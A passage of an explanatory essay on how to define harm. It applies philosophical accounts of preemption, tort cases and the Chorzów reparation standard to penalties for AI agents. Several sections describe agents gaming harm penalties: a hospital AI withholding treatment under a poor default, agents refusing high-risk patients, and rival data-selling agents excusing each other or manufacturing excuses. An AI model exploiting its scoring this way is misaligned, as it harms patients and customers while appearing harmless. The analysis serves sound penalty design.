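| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with a penalty weight of 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned with a penalty weight of 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Learned with a penalty weight of 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

These figures assume a correlation of zero. At a weight of 5, the penalty reduced the harm rate by 70% and the average outcome by 16%. With correlations of 0.5 and 1, the harm rate at that weight was 0.109 and 0.113, so the improvement doesn't depend on assuming zero correlation. But the harm rates are estimates from the assumed model, and nobody observed which patients would have done better on the reference drugs.

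The harm rate also counts small losses the same as large ones, the fault that Sawant and Stensrud identified. Li and colleagues offer a version that measures the size of the loss. Both versions miss delayed damage, as the simplest stepwise inaction baseline does, because each month's harm depends only on that month's outcome. A drug that damages the liver a year later would incur no penalty for that damage.

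### Defaults that are too poor or too generous

With a poor default, an AI can neglect patients without being counted as harming them. Suppose a hospital's AI earns 1 point for every patient it doesn't pay to treat and loses 10 points for each unit of expected harm. If the default is no treatment, withholding treatment 1 counts as no harm, so the AI earns its point and 30 in every 100 patients die who could have lived. If the default is treatment 1, withholding it counts as a harm of 0.3 and the AI loses 3 points, so it provides the treatment. A company that sets its own default therefore has a reason to choose a poor one.

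A default that is too generous causes a different problem. If the comparison is with a perfect cure that doesn't exist, every death counts as harm, whatever caused it. Both treatments then have a harm of 0.2, and a harm-averse agent has no reason to prefer the one that never kills anybody. The same happens at the other extreme, where the default is certain death and nothing the agent does counts as harm. In both cases, the agent ranks its options exactly as it would by expected utility alone, because killing a patient is penalized no more than failing to save one.

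The generous default also gives an agent a reason to avoid difficult work. If harm counts only for the patients the agent accepts, it can lower its total by turning away those most likely to die.

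## Harm that would have happened anyway

In the treatment examples, the only other threat to the patient was a disease. The comparison becomes harder when the other threat is a person about to do the same thing as the agent. Richens and colleagues discuss such a case in an appendix, where Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob, but the most popular philosophical account of harm implies that she didn't.

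This is the counterfactual comparative account, which the formula for medical harm quantifies. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms a person overall if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. The closest world is the one most like ours. In the closest world where Alice leaves the clubs alone, Eve takes them, so Bob is no better off there and Alice hasn't harmed him. Eve hasn't harmed him either, because she never touched the clubs, so the account implies that nobody harmed Bob even though he lost his clubs.

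The same result follows in symbols. Let $a$ be 1 if Alice steals the clubs and 0 if she doesn't, and let $e$ be the same for Eve. Eve steals only if Alice doesn't, so $e = 1 - a$. Bob still has his clubs if neither woman steals them:

$$b = (1-a)(1-e) = (1-a)\,a$$

This is 0 whether $a$ is 0 or 1, so Alice's choice makes no difference to Bob.

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces a harm that a second cause would otherwise have produced. The second cause needn't be a person. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. An account that measures harm against what would otherwise have happened implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

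In a second case from Richens and colleagues, what would have happened otherwise does seem to matter. Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can shoot Bob, who then dies painlessly. Many people think that Alice didn't harm Bob, because Eve would otherwise have tortured him to death. A good account of harm should therefore count Eve's plans in the second case and ignore them in the first.

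### Holding Eve's conduct fixed

Richens and colleagues point out that Alice's theft both takes Bob's clubs and stops Eve from taking them. Their path-specific harm counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. To measure Alice's direct harm to Bob, they imagine that she didn't steal the clubs but keep Eve's conduct as it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so $e$ stays at 0 and Bob keeps his clubs in the imagined case. If the clubs are worth 1 to him, Alice's direct harm is 1.

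The same method makes the shooting harmful. Suppose survival is worth 2 to Bob, a painless death 1, and death by torture 0. If we hold fixed that Eve didn't torture him, Bob would have lived without the shot, and the direct harm is $2 - 1 = 1$. If we let Eve's conduct change, he would have died by torture without the shot, so the shot leaves him better off by $1 - 0 = 1$. Richens and colleagues choose the second comparison here because Alice fired to change what Eve would do.

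They also show that the causal structure can't determine the choice of baseline. In a third case, Bob has \$2 in a marketplace. Alice steals \$1, and the theft alerts Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing all \$2. The equations and the numbers are the same as for the shooting, with 2 for keeping the money, 1 for losing a dollar and 0 for losing both. Yet most people would say Alice harmed Bob.

Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the person building the model an extra choice, with no principle for deciding which paths to use. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers already make such choices. For instance, patients who don't get the drug in a badly designed trial might receive extra care. To find out what the drug itself does, a researcher would leave out the effect of that care.

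This reply works for a researcher, who can report both figures and explain what each one measures, but it is less helpful for a designer who needs a single penalty. If an AI could choose the paths itself, it would presumably include Eve's conduct whenever doing so would excuse a theft.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues avoid choosing paths by using a more elaborate test of causation. An event harms a person under their definition if it meets two conditions:

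- The person's actual utility is below a default utility.
- The event, in place of some alternative, caused the actual outcome in place of a better one.

To apply the second condition, we can hold any set of facts at their actual values while we imagine the alternative. The event counts as a cause if the alternative leads to a better outcome with some such set held fixed. Strict harm has a third condition, that the person is no better off than they would have been under the alternative with nothing held fixed.

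Suppose the default is that Bob has his clubs. Alice harmed him, because he is below the default and would have kept the clubs if she hadn't stolen them and Eve's conduct had stayed the same. If nothing is held fixed, he would have lost the clubs anyway, so Alice's theft made him no better off and the harm is also strict.

If the default for the shooting is that Bob lives, Alice harmed him but not strictly, because the alternative was torture. Strict harm therefore gives the answer most people want in both cases. However, it does so for the theft only because Alice took exactly as much as Eve would have. In the marketplace case, Bob is a dollar better off than if Eve had robbed him, so Alice didn't strictly harm him. A thief can therefore avoid doing strict harm by leaving the victim slightly more than the next thief would have.

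Choosing a different default can distinguish the marketplace case from the shooting. If the default for the captive is death by torture, his outcome is better than the default, so the first condition fails. But then the person who sets the default is deciding whether the captive was harmed, which we hoped to settle with the definition. Beckers and colleagues accept this and regard the flexibility as a strength. They give the example of tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in European countries where they can't.

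In their main example, an autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary vehicle that it is on course to hit within 8 seconds. The autonomous car's driver, also called Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence instead of alerting him. Bob is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision with the vehicle. Suppose being uninjured is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0. If the software could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

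Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add an alert to the car's options, the software strictly harmed him. The definition identifies exactly what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle who is right. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to leave options out of the software, because the comparison doesn't include an alert that the software can't give.

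Richens and colleagues raise several objections. In one, a soldier is drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. The first sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Under the definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the soldier would have lived if the officer had tried to rescue him and the first sniper had still held fire. But that combination was impossible, because a rescue attempt would have made the first sniper shoot.

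This is a strong objection, because holding a second person's conduct fixed also gave the right answer about Alice. Richens and colleagues can avoid the result because they decide case by case what to hold fixed. Their decision about the officer seems correct, but it doesn't follow from a rule.

Another objection concerns harm that someone else repairs. Alice steals money from Bob's credit card, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had before the theft, Eve's gift brings him back to it, so Alice counts as not having harmed him. Path-specific harm handles this better by holding Eve's gift fixed. Bob would then have had the extra money without the theft, so Alice's direct harm is the full amount she stole.

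### Comparing with doing nothing

Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* proposes a simpler test, under which an act harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent left them alone. Immerman wants to solve a version of the preemption problem in which both threats come from the same person. In his example, Knight chokes Phil. Knight has been learning to control his anger, and if he hadn't choked Phil, he would have torn off Phil's limbs. Under the plain counterfactual account, the choking did Phil no harm. Bradley objected that this lets people make their violence beneficial just by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do something much worse.

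If Knight had done nothing to Phil, Phil would have been unhurt, so the choking was a harm. Hanna reaches the same verdict by asking what would have happened if Knight hadn't acted on his basic intention to hurt Phil. Immerman objects that Knight might also be under the delusion that beating people with a baseball bat improves them. Without the intention to hurt Phil, Knight would then have beaten him out of kindness, and Hanna's test would again imply that the choking was not a harm.

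Immerman's test is close to the baselines from machine learning. *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* defines "doing nothing" as doing nothing for the same period as the action, so the length of that period can change the verdict. Suppose Batman gives Robin some golf clubs and then takes them back. If we consider both acts together, Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, which matches the result under the inaction baseline. If we consider only the last act, Batman harmed him, which matches the result under the stepwise inaction baseline. Immerman accepts both answers and thinks they explain why our intuitions conflict.

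But the test doesn't help with the two thieves. If Alice had done nothing, Eve would have stolen the clubs, so by this test Alice did no harm. In a more serious case, two rival gangs have each ordered the murder of a politician, and the narrator kills him knowing that the rival would otherwise have done so. Immerman accepts that this doesn't harm the politician either.

He defends this by considering a person who is about to die anyway. He thinks killing them in a slightly less painful way doesn't harm them at all, so it would be strange if killing them in exactly the way they would have died harmed them enormously. This argument is persuasive for the painless shooting, where Alice acts for Bob's sake, but much less so for the murder, because it would also excuse a gangster whose victim was about to die in a slightly more painful way.

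Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, found a different problem, which arises when an agent does several things at once. For example, Alexander kicks Brian hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him even without singing. Suppose the kick lowers Brian's welfare by 10 and the song raises it by 6, leaving him at −4. If Alexander had done nothing, Brian would be at 0, so the test implies that the singing harmed him.

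The reverse case is more worrying, where the kick leaves the victim 6 units worse off and the song leaves them 10 units better off. The victim ends up at +4, so the test implies that the kick did no harm. The same mistake would hide the harm done by an AI assistant that sells a customer's address while booking their flights, as long as the booking is worth more to the customer than their privacy.

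Comparing each act alone with doing nothing fixes these examples but fails in others. Johansson and Risberg imagine someone who injects a person with two chemicals at once. Either chemical alone causes terrible pain, but together they cause enormous pleasure. By this test, each injection harmed the person, even though the person enjoyed the result and would have suffered if given only one.

Johansson and Risberg had earlier raised a case in which doing nothing exposes the victim to a second attacker. Phil asks Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If he hadn't, he would have given Phil correct directions. But if Knight had ignored Phil completely, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's equally violent brother would have choked him. The plain counterfactual account implies that Knight harmed Phil, and Immerman's account implies that he didn't. Johansson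 and Risberg now concede that Immerman's answer isn't obviously unacceptable, because Phil was already on his way to the brother.

A version of the expected-conduct baseline that compares Alice with someone who meets their moral obligations doesn't help either, because Eve would still have taken the clubs if Alice had met her obligation not to steal. Immerman also objects that people can have an obligation to do harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does what a parent should, and still harms the dog. The obligation-based comparison is better at explaining why neglecting a pet is harmful, whereas Immerman has to say that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm.

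### Comparing with how Bob was before

Comparing Bob with how he was before the theft avoids these difficulties, because it needs no prediction about Eve. He had his clubs, and now he doesn't. But this comparison alone doesn't show who was responsible. Immerman describes a patient whose disease is getting steadily worse. A treatment slows the decline, but the patient is still worse off afterwards than before, so a simple comparison over time implies that the treatment was harmful.

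Zhou avoids this by defining an event as harming a person if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. The disease, not the treatment, caused the decline, so the treatment did no harm. Alice caused Bob to lose the clubs he had, so she harmed him, regardless of what Eve was planning. Of the accounts discussed so far, this one explains the case of the two thieves most naturally.

Comparing someone's state with their earlier state works less well for rescues. Immerman describes pushing a pedestrian out of the path of a car, so that they fall and skin a knee. The push leaves them worse off than a moment earlier, but it also saves their life. Zhou's definition concerns harm in some respect, so he can accept that the push harmed the pedestrian's knee and leave open whether it harmed them overall. Overall harm is difficult to assess because, if a benefit must also be an improvement on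 an earlier state, saving someone's life doesn't benefit them, as they were already alive. The painless shooting raises the same problem, since Bob was alive before Alice fired and hadn't yet been tortured.

Some victims also have no earlier state to compare against. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2024) gives the example of a woman who takes a medication before she becomes pregnant and whose child is born with a painful condition. The child was never better off, so Unruh counts a person as suffering harm if they are either worse off than before or badly off in absolute terms.

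### Accepting the verdict or dropping the concept

Hanna defends the counterfactual account by distinguishing harm in one respect from harm overall. Surgery that saves a patient's life harms them in one respect, because it cuts them open, but benefits them overall. Similarly, Batman's heart attack harmed him in one respect but not overall. He had good reason to want to live but little reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him.

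Hanna uses an idea from the philosopher Neil Feit to explain how a heart attack can harm a man who was about to die anyway. Feit's idea is that several events can harm someone together even if none does so alone. Batman would have lived if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had occurred. Likewise, Bob would still have the clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them and Eve hadn't set out to steal them.

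This explains Bob's loss without making Alice its only cause. But it also implies that her theft was harmless overall, which seems too generous to her. Even if Bob doesn't care who has his clubs, he has good reason to care that people keep deciding to steal them.

In Aaron Thieme's question-centred account, a situation raises a question about what would be good for someone, and we compare only the acts that bear on that question. People who disagree about the two thieves are then disagreeing about whether to ask "Should Alice steal the clubs, given that Eve is coming?" or "Should anyone steal the clubs?"

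Bradley drew a more drastic conclusion from preemption and the problem of omissions. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed that moral theory replace it with concepts that have fewer problems. We could still describe the case fully without the word "harm": Alice took the clubs, she had no right to, Bob lost them, and he would have lost them anyway. This seems workable for a philosopher, and perhaps for an accident investigator. A designer could also penalize specific acts, such as taking other people's property, but would have to list them in advance.

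| Account | Alice steals the clubs | Alice shoots Bob to prevent torture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counterfactual | No harm | Benefit |
| Path-specific, with Eve's conduct fixed | Harm | Harm |
| Default utility, with Bob unharmed as the default | Strict harm | Harm, but not strict |
| Worse than nothing | No harm | No harm |
| Caused to be worse off than before | Harm | Harm in one respect |
| Hanna's distinction | Harm in one respect only | Harm in one respect only |

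### Whether Eve would really have done it

The examples stipulate what Eve would have done, but in real cases there may be no fact about what someone would have done. In *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard way of evaluating counterfactuals leaves the value of any event for a person extremely indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. For example, if Alice had left the clubs alone, Eve might have stolen them or lost her nerve, or Bob might have driven off with them and had a fatal crash.

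In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that these accounts get most ordinary cases wrong, as well as the unusual ones that most critics describe. He says it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they wouldn't have been. If he is right, preemption is only a small part of the problem with counterfactual accounts.

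A natural reply is to use probabilities, as Richens and colleagues do. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Eve would have taken the clubs if Alice hadn't. Bob then had a 20% chance of keeping them, so Alice's theft did him an expected harm of 0.2. This gives a definite answer even if there is no fact about what Eve would have done. But most people wouldn't say that Alice did a fifth of the harm of an ordinary theft. Using probabilities makes preemption a matter of degree but doesn't solve it.

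### A falling boy, a wounded leg and a diseased spine

Courts have to answer this question to decide what a defendant owes. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (Supreme Court of New Hampshire, 1932), a boy lost his balance high on a bridge, grabbed one of the company's electric wires and was electrocuted. The company had a duty to protect him from live wires but not from falling. The court held that his loss depended on what would have happened to him if the wire had carried no current.

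Suppose his future earnings would have been worth 100 if he had been healthy and 40 if the fall had crippled him.

| What would have happened without the current | Loss of future earnings |
|---|---|
| He regains his balance | 100 |
| The fall cripples him | 40 |
| The fall kills him | 0 |

In the last case, the company would be liable only for any conscious suffering the shock caused. The court left it to a jury to decide which of these would have happened. The ruling applies the plain counterfactual account to a death, so the boy's bad luck reduces the company's liability.

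English courts took a different view when the second threat came from another wrongdoer. In *Baker v Willoughby*, a careless driver injured a man's leg in 1964. Three years later, before the trial, a robber shot him in the same leg and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that the shooting had ended his responsibility because the injured leg was gone. The Court of Appeal agreed, but in 1969 the House of Lords held that the driver still owed damages for the original disability after the amputation.

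Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stiff leg costs the victim 10 a year and a missing leg costs 30. Without the driver, the victim would still have lost the leg and 30 a year, so the driver made no difference after the shooting. The robber shot a man whose leg was already stiff, so he added only 20. Each comparison is reasonable by itself, but together they leave the two wrongdoers owing 20 a year for a loss of 30. The Lords made the driver keep paying 10 to cover the full loss.

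*Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981) involved a later illness instead of a later crime. A man hurt his back when he slipped at work in 1973, and the injury halved his earning capacity. In 1976, before the trial, he developed an unrelated spinal disease that left him unable to work. The House of Lords held that his employer owed him nothing for lost earnings after that point. Courts ordinarily reduce damages to allow for the chance that some other misfortune would have reduced the person's earnings anyway, and here they didn't need to guess, because the misfortune had already happened. Several of the judges criticized the reasoning in *Baker*, but they didn't overrule it.

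The results of the three cases are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because they all fit a baseline that leaves out every wrongful act but keeps accidents and diseases. If nobody had done anything wrong, the man in *Baker* would have had two good legs, the man in *Jobling* would still have become too ill to work, and the boy on the bridge would still have lost his balance. Under this baseline, Alice harms Bob if the other threat to his clubs is Eve, but not if it is a flood that was about to wash them away.

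### Agents that excuse each other

A similar gap appears when designers score AI agents against the plain counterfactual. In a military example from Beckers and colleagues, a drone's only objective is the welfare of a group of refugees. It has to decide whether to bomb one of two nearby camps. One belongs to the refugees and the other to rebels who are about to kill them all, but the drone isn't sure which is which. It bombs the refugees by mistake. Because the rebels would have killed them anyway, the plain counterfactual account implies that the bombing did them no harm.

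The drone in this example was trying to help, but a less benevolent agent could look for victims whom someone else is about to harm. Suppose two AI agents work for rival companies and each holds the same customer's private records. A buyer will pay for the records only once. If an agent sells them, it gains 5 points and the customer loses 100. Each agent also loses 1 point for every unit of harm it does.

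If an agent thinks that the other will sell the records with probability $p$ when it doesn't, its expected score for selling is

$$5 - 100(1-p)$$

This is above zero whenever $p$ is greater than 0.95. If both agents are known to be honest, selling would score −95 for either of them. If both are known to be ready to sell, whichever sells first scores 5 and is counted as having done no harm. Because each agent's willingness to hurt the customer removes the harm from the other's score, neither has a reason to change.

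An agent could also create its own excuse by telling a rival about the buyer. A stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts would then include the rival's plans when the agent decided whether to sell. An inaction baseline wouldn't, because the rival would never have heard about the buyer if the agent had done nothing from the start.

Holding the rival's conduct fixed solves the original problem, because the rival didn't actually sell anything. If the agent hadn't sold the records, the customer would have kept their privacy, so the agent scores −95. But suppose the buyer accepts copies from both agents, and they sell at the same moment. If we hold each agent's sale fixed when scoring the other, the customer would have lost their privacy either way, and both agents score 5. Hanna describes a similar case in which two bullets hit a person at once and either would have been fatal.

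For such cases, we need to compare what happened with a world in which neither agent sold the records. The definition from Beckers and colleagues allows this, because the two sales together can count as the cause. Immerman also suggests asking whether a set of actions was harmful, but he does not say how to divide the harm between the people who acted.

In training, how the penalty is divided can determine whether the agents sell. If the two agents share it equally, each scores $5 - 50 = -45$ and neither sells. If 25 agents sell at once, each loses 4 and gains 1 overall, so the customer is again unprotected. To deter any number of agents, the designer has to penalize each of them the full 100. That would be absurd as compensation, since the customer would collect 2,500 for a loss of 100, but training penalties don't have to add up to the loss.

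If the baseline leaves out every other wrongdoer, an agent might refuse to protect people from them. Immerman describes someone who dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver. Under a baseline without the drunk driver, she would have crossed the road unhurt, so her rescuer counts as having harmed her. A robot penalized for the injury but not for standing still would let the car hit her.

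## The Chorzów factory and the legal duty to restore

In *Baker v Willoughby*, the victim's loss changed between the accident and the trial. Similarly, a factory may be worth much more or much less by the time a court decides what someone owes for taking it, so the court has to choose a date for valuing it as well as a baseline.

International lawyers usually begin with *Case Concerning The Factory At Chorzów* (1928), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, which heard disputes between states in the interwar period. German companies ran a nitrate factory in Chorzów, a town in Upper Silesia, an industrial region that Germany and Poland divided in 1922. As the court recounted in *Case concerning certain German interests in Polish Upper Silesia* (1925), a delegate of the Polish government took control of the factory, including movable property, patents and licences.

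The Geneva Convention of 1922 protected German property in Polish Upper Silesia. Torres (2021), in *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation*, explains that Poland could expropriate only certain assets, such as large industrial companies, and only on conditions such as giving notice first. The aim was to keep the region's economy running. Poland seized the factory without following these rules, so the seizure was unlawful. Germany first asked for the factory back. But by then Poland had been using it for more than five years, and it was no longer the same factory economically or legally, so Germany asked for money instead.

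### What Poland owed

The court ruled that reparation must "wipe-out all the consequences of the illegal act" and re-establish the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without it. This is an expected-conduct baseline, and the convention defined what the other countries could expect of Poland. Since Poland only had to leave the factory alone, an inaction baseline would give the same result here.

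The two baselines differ when a state may take property but must pay for it. The court said that if Poland had had the right to expropriate and had merely failed to pay, it would have owed the factory's value at the date of the taking, plus interest. This follows from the same baseline, because if Poland had done its duty in that case, the companies would have lost the factory and received its price. Under an inaction baseline, they would have kept the factory and any later rise in its value.

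Because the seizure was unlawful, Poland owed the factory's value at the date of payment, plus any other loss the seizure had caused. The court's main reason was that the convention would otherwise have had little point. If Poland owed the same amount for an unlawful seizure as for a lawful one, it would lose nothing by ignoring the prohibition.

In *Compensation for Expropriation*, Mendelson (1985) argues that the court treated the property's full value as the minimum in every case, and that an unlawful taking costs more only because the state must also pay for consequential losses, such as lost profits. His account seems incomplete, because the judgment mentions both the extra losses and the later date. But his idea of a minimum matters when the property loses value.

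The court then had to find out what the factory would have been worth. It asked experts for the value in 1922 and for the profits the companies would probably have made since then. It also asked what the factory would now be worth if it had stayed in German hands and had either remained much as it was or grown like the companies' other plants, such as the one at Piesteritz in Germany. The experts could therefore use a similar factory that had not been seized to estimate how the one at Chorzów would have developed. Mendelson remarks that commentators have largely overlooked these instructions.

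The experts had not finished their work when Poland and the companies reached an agreement in November 1928. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1929) then closed the case without using its famous rule on reparation to fix a sum for the factory.

### Two baselines in one set of articles

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, completed its articles on the responsibility of states. Article 31 requires full reparation in the Chorzów sense, and the commission combined two baselines to achieve it. Under Article 35, a state must first make restitution by restoring the status quo ante, the situation that existed before the wrongful act. Under Article 36, it must then pay compensation for any damage that restitution does not repair.

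Lawyers had also used "restitution" to mean restoring the situation that would have existed without the wrong. ILSA's *Reparation for Injury*, which reprints the International Law Commission's commentary, explains that the commission instead chose the situation before the wrong, or status quo ante, because restoring it requires only assessing the facts, with no "hypothetical inquiry" into what would otherwise have happened. In an earlier draft, the International Law Commission (1993) had similarly argued that the status quo ante "can be clearly determined".

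A court can order a state to return a ship or release a prisoner without deciding what the ship would have earned or where the prisoner would have gone. Those questions come up only when the court sets compensation, so a dispute about them needn't delay the return or release. The starting-state baseline had the same advantage in the garden example.

The commission's rule still requires some hypothetical questions. A state has to reverse changes only to the extent that they "may be traced to that act". Without this limit, the starting-state baseline would count every later change against the state, as it counted the diner's meal against the agent in the Sushi test. But if a flood damages a seized factory, applying the limit means asking whether the water would have reached it under its old owner too.

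Restoring the earlier situation can also give too much, and the expected-conduct baseline then limits the starting-state one. The commentary mentions a state that convicts a foreigner without telling them they could contact their consulate. Returning the prisoner to their position before the conviction might mean release, but the missing notice never entitled them to that. The International Court of Justice, the Permanent Court's successor, required the state to reconsider the conviction, taking the missing notice into account. The commission writes that restitution in such cases should give the injured state no more than it would have had if the other state had performed its obligation.

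A wrongdoing state must make restitution unless it is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to what the injured state would gain by getting restitution instead of money. The 1993 draft also excused a wrongdoing state if restitution would seriously endanger its political independence or economic stability, unless the injured state would suffer similarly without restitution. The 2001 articles omit that exception, and under their commentary the balance always favours restitution if the injured state's independence or economic stability depends on it.

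Other people may also have come to rely on the new situation. In the *Forests of Central Rhodopia* case, an arbitrator refused to order the return of some forests, partly because their condition had changed and third parties had since acquired rights in them. The commission thinks the weight of such rights should depend on whether those people acted in good faith and without notice of the claim. The inaction baseline has no such test, so an AI gardener using it would fill in the old pond whether the neighbours had planted their vegetables innocently or during a dispute about the water.

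### A plant that gains or loses value

Suppose a state unlawfully seizes a plant worth 100. Five years later, when a court gives judgment, the undisturbed plant would have been worth either 150 or 60. Leaving out interest and lost profits for the moment, the owner receives:

| Measure | If the value rises to 150 | If the value falls to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the taking, as for a lawful expropriation | 100 | 100 |
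| Value at judgment, as in Chorzów | 150 | 60 |
| Return of the plant under Article 35 | A plant worth 150 | A plant worth 60 |
| The higher of the two values | 150 | 100 |

Restoring the status quo ante means returning the plant, not its earlier value, so the owner receives whatever the plant is now worth. This does not make up for five years of lost profits. If those would have been 6 a year, the owner receives another 30 under Article 36, for a total of 180 or 90, depending on the plant's current value. Together, the two articles put the owner where they would have been without the seizure, which is the Chorzów baseline. The law on damaged nature also has to deal with losses between the damage and the repair.

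A state that expropriates lawfully doesn't owe the extra 30. The price a buyer would pay for the plant already includes its expected profits, so adding them would count them twice. The state instead owes interest for late payment, which at 5% a year, without compounding, brings the total to 125.

The figures of 150 and 60 have to describe the plant as it would have been if the state had not taken it, which may differ from the real plant. If the state spent 50 on a new wing, the real plant may be worth 150, but without the seizure it would still be worth 100. If the state let the machines rust, the real plant may be worth 60 instead of 100, and the owner should get 40 along with the plant. If the plant is worth 60 because the price of nitrates fell everywhere, the owner would have lost that 40 anyway.

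### How tribunals chose the date

Most modern disputes of this kind are between a state and a foreign investor, under a treaty that lets the investor take the state to arbitration. Torres reports that most of these treaties require a state to pay the fair market value the investment had immediately before expropriation. They usually contain no rule for unlawful expropriations, so tribunals turn to Chorzów.

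The clearest example is *ADC v. Hungary* (2006). Abdala, Spiller and Zuccon (2007), in *Chorzów's Compensation Standard As Applied In ADC v. Hungary*, describe a 12-year concession to build a new terminal at Budapest airport and to modernize and manage the airport. Hungary took over the operation after changing its law in December 2001. The tribunal found, in an award published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, that Hungary had denied the investors due process and just compensation and had discriminated against them as foreigners.

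The tribunal therefore set aside the treaty's standard and valued the investment at the date of the award. According to italaw, a database of investment awards, the tribunal chose this date to account for the investment's rise in value since the taking. It used discounted cash flow, a method that adds up a business's expected income, counting later income for less. The two claimants received $76.2 million between them.

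The ADC tribunal acknowledged that a rise in value was unusual. Torres notes that the value of an investment usually falls once people hear that the state will expropriate it. Without the expropriation, there would have been no such news and so no such fall. A valuation immediately before the taking avoids part of this problem, but investors may have heard rumours earlier.

In the *Yukos* case, former shareholders of a Russian oil company claimed that Russia had unlawfully expropriated it. The tribunal ruled in 2014 that they were entitled to their losses as valued at the date of the taking or the date of the award, whichever was higher. Those losses were about $22 billion at the taking in 2004 and $67 billion at the award in 2014. The tribunal used the second figure and deducted a quarter because the claimants' side had contributed to what happened, which left about $50 billion.

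The tribunal defended both halves of its rule. If the value rises, the owner has a right to get the property back, so money paid in its place should include the rise. If the value falls, the owner has lost the chance to sell before the fall. Torres reports that the tribunal in *Teinver v. Argentina* accepted the same rule in 2017. The arbitrator Brigitte Stern, dissenting in another case, objected that the rule gives investors the "best of both worlds".

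The rule is a weak description of what would have happened. It assumes that the owner would have kept the property if the price was going to rise and sold it if the price was going to fall. Some owners might have managed this, but few would have done so "in all probability". A better argument for the rule is based on what the other rules encourage states to do.

### What each date rewards

Suppose that when the state seizes the plant, its value has a 4/9 chance of rising to 150 and a 5/9 chance of falling to 60. The average is 100, so a state that can't predict the price expects to pay 100 whether the court uses the value at the taking or at judgment. If the court uses the higher of the two, the state expects to pay about 122, and the owner does better on average than by keeping the plant.

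Some states can predict the price because they control it. A government that plans to lift an export tax may know that a plant worth 100 will soon be worth 150. If it owes only the plant's value when taken, it gains 50 by seizing the plant before lifting the tax. The Chorzów measure removes that gain.

But if the government expects the value to fall, the Chorzów measure makes the unlawful route cheaper. A state that lawfully expropriates a plant that will be worth 60 pays 100, while a state that seizes it unlawfully pays 60. The lawful route still costs more after adding interest to the first figure and lost profits to the second, which brings the totals to 125 and 90. This is the reverse of what the court intended when it insisted that lawful and unlawful takings should not cost the same. Mendelson's minimum and the Yukos rule both prevent this result.

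The valuation date also affects how long each side wants the case to last. In the falling example, the plant loses 8 a year while the lost profits grow by only 6, so a state that owes the value at the award saves 2 each year the case continues. If it owes the value at the taking, it benefits from delay only when it can earn more on the money than the court charges in interest. Under the Yukos rule, the state gains nothing by waiting for a fall, but the owner has a reason to delay, because a later award can include a further rise while the value at the taking remains guaranteed.

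The extra 22 looks like a fine, though the International Law Commission says that compensation isn't meant to punish. A fine may be sensible, since some states will never pay for what they take, but a tribunal that wants to deter seizures would do better to say so than to assume that every investor sells at the right time.

### Doubts about full reparation

The Permanent Court said that its principle seemed to be established by international practice. Álvarez-Zarate, in *Assessing Damages in Customary International Law*, argues that no such practice existed. Before 1928, arbitrators and claims commissions used many methods, and in 1929 the legal scholar Clyde Eagleton thought opinions were so divided that nobody should try to state rules for measuring damages. Álvarez-Zarate says Chorzów became prominent mainly after 2001, when the commission's articles appeared and many arbitrators with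 little background in international law needed an authority to cite.

If he is right, tribunals have treated one judgment as though it were settled custom, which weakens their claim that the rule already binds states. It doesn't weaken the court's argument about lawful and unlawful takings, because that argument doesn't depend on precedent.

Torres finds that states often don't follow the principle. In the second half of the 20th century, they commonly settled claims over expropriated property by negotiating a lump sum, which usually meant partial compensation. They wanted to repair their relations and settle many claims at once. Even in court, practical concerns can matter more than restoring the earlier situation. When Hungary and Slovakia disputed a system of locks and dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice declined to order the full reinstatement of a treaty that events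 had overtaken, and encouraged the two countries to negotiate.

In Chorzów, the claim belonged to Germany, and the companies' losses were only a "convenient scale" for measuring what Poland owed it. Torres notes that no customary rule obliges a state to pass such money on to its injured citizens. Investment treaties instead let investors claim for themselves, but Torres also cites scholars who think that Chorzów's high standard suited the exceptional national interests in Upper Silesia and shouldn't automatically apply to private claims.

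Another concern is that full reparation may cripple the state that owes it. The commission responded by limiting each form of reparation separately. Restitution must not be wholly disproportionate, and compensation excludes indirect and remote damage. These limits control which losses count, but direct and well-proved losses can still leave a poor country owing more than it can pay.

### The hand before, the hand promised and the hand that resulted

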